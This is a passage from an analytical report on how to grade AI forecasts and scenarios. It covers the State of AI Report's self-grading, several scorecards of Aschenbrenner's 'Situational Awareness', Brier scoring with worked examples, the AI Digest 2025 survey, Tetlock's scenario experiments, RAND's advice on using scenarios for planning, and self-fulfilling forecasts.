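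The scenario's schedule may be too slow. In a late July interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. By that estimate, takeoff will more likely than not have begun before the scenario's 2029 agreement.

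## How a set of scenarios is scored, and what it is good for if it cannot be

Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 at 86% and volunteers scored them at 42%, largely because they read the same words differently. A fair grader decides how to read each claim before looking at the outcomes, because afterwards everyone can see which readings would raise or lower the score.

### The steps of a fair grading

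1. Copy out every claim, with its date, before looking anything up. A grader who starts from the news will remember the striking hits and misses and overlook the dull claims.
2. Write down what would make each claim true: the measure, the source, the deadline, and what to do if the source stops publishing.
3. Mark the claims that nobody can test, and report how many there are. If 30 of a text's 40 claims are too vague to judge, a good score on the other ten says little about the text.
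4. Group the claims that stand or fall together.
5. Choose a baseline, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and score it by the same rules.
6. Give the list to someone other than the author, ideally to two people who grade separately.

The fourth step can change a score more than any argument about wording. Suppose a timeline makes twelve claims, of which eight are versions of the prediction that AI models will improve quickly, and the other four concern a law, a strike, a merger and an election. If the models improve quickly and the other four claims fail, the timeline scores 8 out of 12, or 67%. If the grader counts the eight as one claim, it scores 1 out of 5, or 20%.

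How partial hits are counted matters nearly as much. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the next edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. For the 2025 predictions, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses, giving half a point for partial hits raises the score from 20% to 45%.

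The authors grade themselves, which breaks the sixth step, but they never edit the original wording, and they publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can object. They reasonably reject a coin flip as the baseline, because they deliberately predict unusual events, but they don't supply a better one. If well-informed readers would have given each event a 20% chance, about 14 of the 69 should have happened, and 33 hits would be impressive. If readers would have said 45%, the expected number would be 31, close to the actual result.

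### Three gradings of one essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions and finds three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also draws on two earlier gradings, a numerical audit by Nathan Delisle from June 2025 and an evaluation by Jamie Harris from March 2026. The first and last of the three compare like this:

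| Prediction | Audit, June 2025 | Scorecard, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about 3.2-fold a year | Roughly supported | On track |
| Investment climbs towards a trillion dollars | On schedule, but the largest single cluster is behind | On track, even ahead |
| AI revenue runs at $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | First checkpoint met, later ones doubtful | Behind, but no verdict |
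| Open-source AI fades | Not graded | Wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Plausible if supply and investment hold up | Open |

The graders disagree about Aschenbrenner's worst miss. The March evaluation named revenue, while the June scorecard named open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The audit could not have named open-source models because it covered only quantities.

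The open-source verdict depends on the scorecard's rule for ambiguous claims, which is to grade the meaning a careful reader would have taken away in 2024. Aschenbrenner expected the best algorithms to stay secret and give the United States a lasting lead, but by mid-2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. On a narrower reading, that the very best models stay proprietary, the prediction has held up. When a commenter argued that open models were still far behind, the scorecard's author defended the verdict but conceded that the margin wasn't huge.

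Whether the revenue prediction came true depends on whose revenue counts. For the first checkpoint, $10 billion by early 2025, the audit counted Microsoft's whole AI business, which was running at $13 billion. The March evaluation's most generous figure was $60 billion, while the scorecard cites roughly $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. The figures for the two companies were soon out of date. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI above $40 billion in August. Together, the two companies passed $100 billion within weeks of the deadline. If the prediction was about a single company, Anthropic was still about a third short of $100 billion.

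The March verdict also compared a March figure with a target for the middle of the year. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months, so reaching $100 billion at the end of June implies about $71 billion at the end of March. On that schedule, $60 billion is only about six weeks late.

Splitting claims differently has a similar effect. The audit separated total investment from the size of the largest cluster of chips working on one job. Investment was on schedule, but the largest known clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, well below the roughly 300,000 expected from the trend. The scorecard has only one row for investment, so it omits this shortfall.

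The agreement on the first row is weaker than it looks because the scorecard's 2026 verdict relies on the 2025 audit. That audit also accepted a wide scatter, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) above or below the trend. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to June 2025, the trend predicted about 13-fold growth in computing power, so anything from 4-fold to 42-fold growth falls within that scatter. Fourfold growth would be a little over half the predicted pace.

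Predictions graded "on track" are also still unresolved. Of the eight predictions, only the open-source one has been graded right or wrong, and even that grade can change. The scorecard's author will return it to "open" if open models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. Stating such conditions in advance is good practice that few graders follow. But the condition for the most important prediction, AGI by 2027, is unfinished. The author will mark it wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by January 2028, and has asked readers to help define "meaningful".

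Claude did much of the research and drafting for the scorecard, as its author discloses. Claude's developer sells AI, so the evidence on how fast AI is progressing was gathered by a model from a company in that business. The author takes responsibility for the grades, but a second grader who gathered evidence separately would be a better safeguard.

### Scoring odds with the Brier score

A grader can directly score a forecaster's odds for a set of scenarios if the scenarios exclude one another and cover every case, so that exactly one will turn out to be true and the odds add up to 100%. AI 2027's two endings don't cover every case, because they leave out every future without superintelligence in the 2020s. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios don't either. They put the share of work done with AI at the start of 2030 at 4%, 12% or 30%, and the real figure will almost certainly be something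 else.

Turning the points into ranges solves this. If each boundary is the geometric mean of the two points on either side of it, the scenarios become "below 7%", "7 to 19%" and "above 19%". The share will fall into exactly one range, as long as everyone agrees beforehand how to measure it.

The usual measure of how good the odds were is the Brier score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* defines it as the sum of squared deviations between forecasts and outcomes:

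Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to scenario i, and oᵢ is 1 if that scenario happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in the wrong scenario.

Suppose forecaster A gives the three ranges 60%, 30% and 10%, and forecaster B gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. The share turns out to be 11%, so the middle scenario happens:

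- A: (0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86
- B: (0.2 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38

B did better. A simple baseline, a third for each scenario, scores 0.67, so A also did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. The other outcomes would have given these scores:

| What happens | A | B | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
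| 7 to 19% | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Above 19% | 1.26 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If A believes the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, A can expect an average score of 0.54 by saying so. If A instead claimed to be certain of the lowest range, A would expect to score 0 in six cases out of ten and 2 in the other four, for a worse average of 0.8.

But one outcome is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. B gave the middle scenario 50% and A gave it 30%, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now think there is about a 63% chance that B's odds were the right ones (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3)). A set of scenarios for 2030 produces only one result, while forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by covering many events. In the contests run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock's team studied over a million forecasts on more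 than 500 events.

One result may reveal little, as the odds that Karger and colleagues collected from four groups show. The groups' average odds score between 0.50 and 0.62 if progress turns out to be slow, between 0.45 and 0.55 if it is moderate, and between 1.01 and 1.15 if it is rapid. The groups gave such similar odds that none of these outcomes would clearly show which group understands AI best.

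The Brier score also ignores the order of the scenarios. Suppose two people each gave "slow" progress a 20% chance, and progress turned out to be slow. The first put the remaining 80% on "moderate" and the second put it on "rapid". Both score 1.28, although the first was closer. A grader can fix this by scoring two yes-or-no questions instead, whether progress was at least moderate and whether it was rapid. Counting only the squared error in the probability given to "yes", the first person scores 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 and the second 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28.

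### The AI Digest survey as a baseline

A scenario about AI in 2025 needs to be compared with other predictions for 2025. Around the start of that year, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to forecast AI progress over the next twelve months. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters put the chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%.

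The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research, four of OpenAI's own risk ratings, revenue, and public concern. The last column of the next table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected, the same ratio a pace multiplier gives for a timeline.

| | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Real change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
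| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

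The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suspects, from the reasons forecasters gave, that many ignored the trend on Cybench or thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

The revenue forecast had the largest error in dollars, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents would have guessed too low even from that figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold.

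A baseline forecast of no change in public concern would have been off by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median respondent was off by almost 1.4.

The forecasts of risk ratings were given as probabilities, so they can be graded with the Brier score. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be "yes", the score is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to "yes". The three scores are 0.32, 0.245 and 0.98, which average 0.515. This is slightly worse than the 0.5 earned by answering 50% each time, mainly because of the forecast on weapons, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone. The forecast for a fourth rating, persuasion, could not be scored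 because OpenAI dropped the category.

The AI 2027 scenario predicted revenue more accurately than the survey did. Its figure for the leading company was only about 10% too low, while the survey's median for the three companies together was 47% too low. AI 2027 was less accurate on SWE-bench, where the best score had risen by mid-2025 only a fifth as much as it predicted. Over the whole year, the score rose a little more than half as much as the survey's respondents expected. Both the scenario and the survey overestimated how worried the public would become. On average, progress on the five benchmarks was 1.15 times as fast as the survey's median forecasts, but the AI 2027 team estimated that reality had moved at about 0.65 times the pace of its scenario.

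These results slightly favour separate questions, at least for benchmarks, but the two forecasts differ in other ways. AI 2027 came out some months after most of the survey's respondents could have answered, so its authors had newer revenue figures. AI 2027's score of 0.65 also covers more than benchmarks. The survey's figure is the median of hundreds of people's answers, so individual errors partly cancel, whereas AI 2027 had five authors. A better test would randomly assign people to answer the same questions either directly or after writing a scenario.

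### Tetlock's scenario experiments

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, tried something close to that test. Consultants had long told companies that imagining a wider range of futures would cure their overconfidence. Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after. He reports the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, and *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about the book, describes three findings.

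Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards they thought every outcome more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. The exercise also made them less accurate, because it raised their probabilities for things that never happened. It misled open-minded experts working on their own speciality the most. Tetlock calls open-minded thinkers "foxes" and people with one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually predict better, but the exercise misled hedgehogs less because they tend to scoff at odd possibilities.

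In an invented example, an expert gives Canada's break-up a 20% chance and its survival 80%. She then considers particular routes to break-up: Quebec might leave alone (20%), Quebec's departure might split the rest (15%), or a western province might go first (15%). Each figure looks modest, but together they give break-up 50%. Survival still has 80%, so the total is 130%. Dividing everything by 1.3 restores the total to 100% but leaves break-up at 38%, almost twice her original estimate. Rescaling can't undo the distortion because she considered break-up in detail but not survival.

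This goes further than the conjunction fallacy, because the details of several stories raise the probability readers give to the whole set. Anyone who estimates the odds of AI 2027 and AI 2040 after reading both should check how much probability is left for futures that nobody has written up.

The effect doesn't seem inevitable. In the later tournaments, Tetlock's team gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year, some in scenarios and others in probability. *Better forecasting* describes this as a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgment. The scenario training covered drivers, assumptions, and best and worst cases, but it also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, a rule the experts in the Canadian exercise had overlooked. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock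 and Scoblic, 2021) follows up the pair's earlier proposal to combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting.

Forecasts about distant dates can also be scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Life after AGI would change quickly if it resembles AI 2040, so it is probably harder to forecast. But forecasts for 2050 can still be scored when that year comes if people write down their probabilities now.

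### Scenarios as planning tools

Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND report that governments should use AGI forecasts mainly to structure their planning, because nobody has a track record of forecasting an event that happens only once. Language models drafted most of the report's text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors checked every reference because the drafts sometimes cited papers that didn't exist. They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but they acknowledge that different models could share blind spots. Readers can check the reasoning in the argument below, so it matters little who drafted it.

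Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick plausible scenarios that would matter a great deal and that the country is unprepared for. Planners can treat AGI the same way, using scenarios first to find gaps in their preparations. In the timeline at the beginning of this report, a regulator licenses AI systems to see patients unsupervised in 2031. A hospital that works through this scenario may notice that its insurance covers mistakes by doctors but not by software. It can check this in its current contract, so the finding is useful even if the licence is never granted.

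People can also use a scenario to decide when to reconsider their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. But they also warn against committing in advance to a fixed response when a milestone is reached. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Both pieces of advice can be followed if reaching a milestone starts a review without settling its outcome in advance.

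Different decisions need different triggers. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a risk as soon as it exists, so security measures have to respond to what models can do. Retraining and unemployment insurance can respond to job losses that have already appeared, but these programmes take years to set up, so governments have to start building them before the losses begin.

The third use is rehearsal. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. If officials mean different things by AGI, it is better that they find out in an exercise than in a crisis.

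Planning requires odds, but rough ones are enough. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss in one scenario, it is worth the money if that scenario has more than a 5% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 40% can therefore agree on the measure. Some investments, such as building the expertise to test AI systems, are useful in most scenarios, so the decision to make them hardly depends on the odds.

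Sarma and colleagues also give the main objection, which is that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the possible loss is large enough. With a loss of $10 trillion, the same $1 billion pays off at a chance of one in 10,000, and nobody can tell such a chance from one ten times smaller. Too much caution also does harm that is spread out and hard to see, as when a badly designed rule keeps research from starting. Tetlock's result implies that planners are also likely to overrate a vivid scenario's odds after spending a week on it, which makes the problem worse. They could at least detect the shift by writing down the odds of every scenario before the exercise and again afterwards.

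### When a scenario changes what it predicts

A widely read scenario can change the events it describes. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, and chip companies then built their shared plans around the trend. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Sarma and colleagues quote the remark.

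Forecasts of rapid AI progress could work the same way, by attracting money and talent. In the scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay, his claim about investment is the most clearly vindicated, but it is also the one that wealthy readers could most easily help make true. The essay's contribution to that investment is unknown but was probably small compared with that of the companies' own sales. A grader who wants to measure insight should still give more weight to claims that readers couldn't influence, such as those about how much ability a given amount of computing power would produce.

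A warning can make a forecast look wrong by prompting people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI accident has a 40% chance if nobody acts. She publishes that figure, governments respond, and the risk falls to 10%. If there is no accident, which is now the most likely outcome, her forecast gets a Brier score of 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, and a rival who had said 10% gets 0.02. She looks like the worse forecaster, although the risk fell to the rival's figure because of her warning.

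She could try to allow for her own influence. If the risk falls in a straight line as the published figure p rises, from 40% when p is zero to 10% when p is 40%, then:

risk = 0.40 − 0.75 × p

The published figure equals the resulting risk when p = 0.40 / 1.75, or about 23%. Publishing that figure makes her forecast accurate, but the risk is then more than twice as high as if she had published 40%. A forecaster who cares about her score and one who wants to prevent accidents would therefore publish different numbers.

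A better solution is for the forecaster to publish two numbers, one for what happens if nobody reacts and one for what she expects to happen. The first is a conditional forecast, and graders should set it aside if people do react. The AI Futures Project did something similar in August 2026, when it limited its forecasts to a world in which nobody slows AI down. But someone has to decide what counts as breaking such a condition. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, which could cancel the forecast or just move its dates by two weeks. If the forecasters decide this only after they know whether they were right, they can use the condition to excuse any miss.
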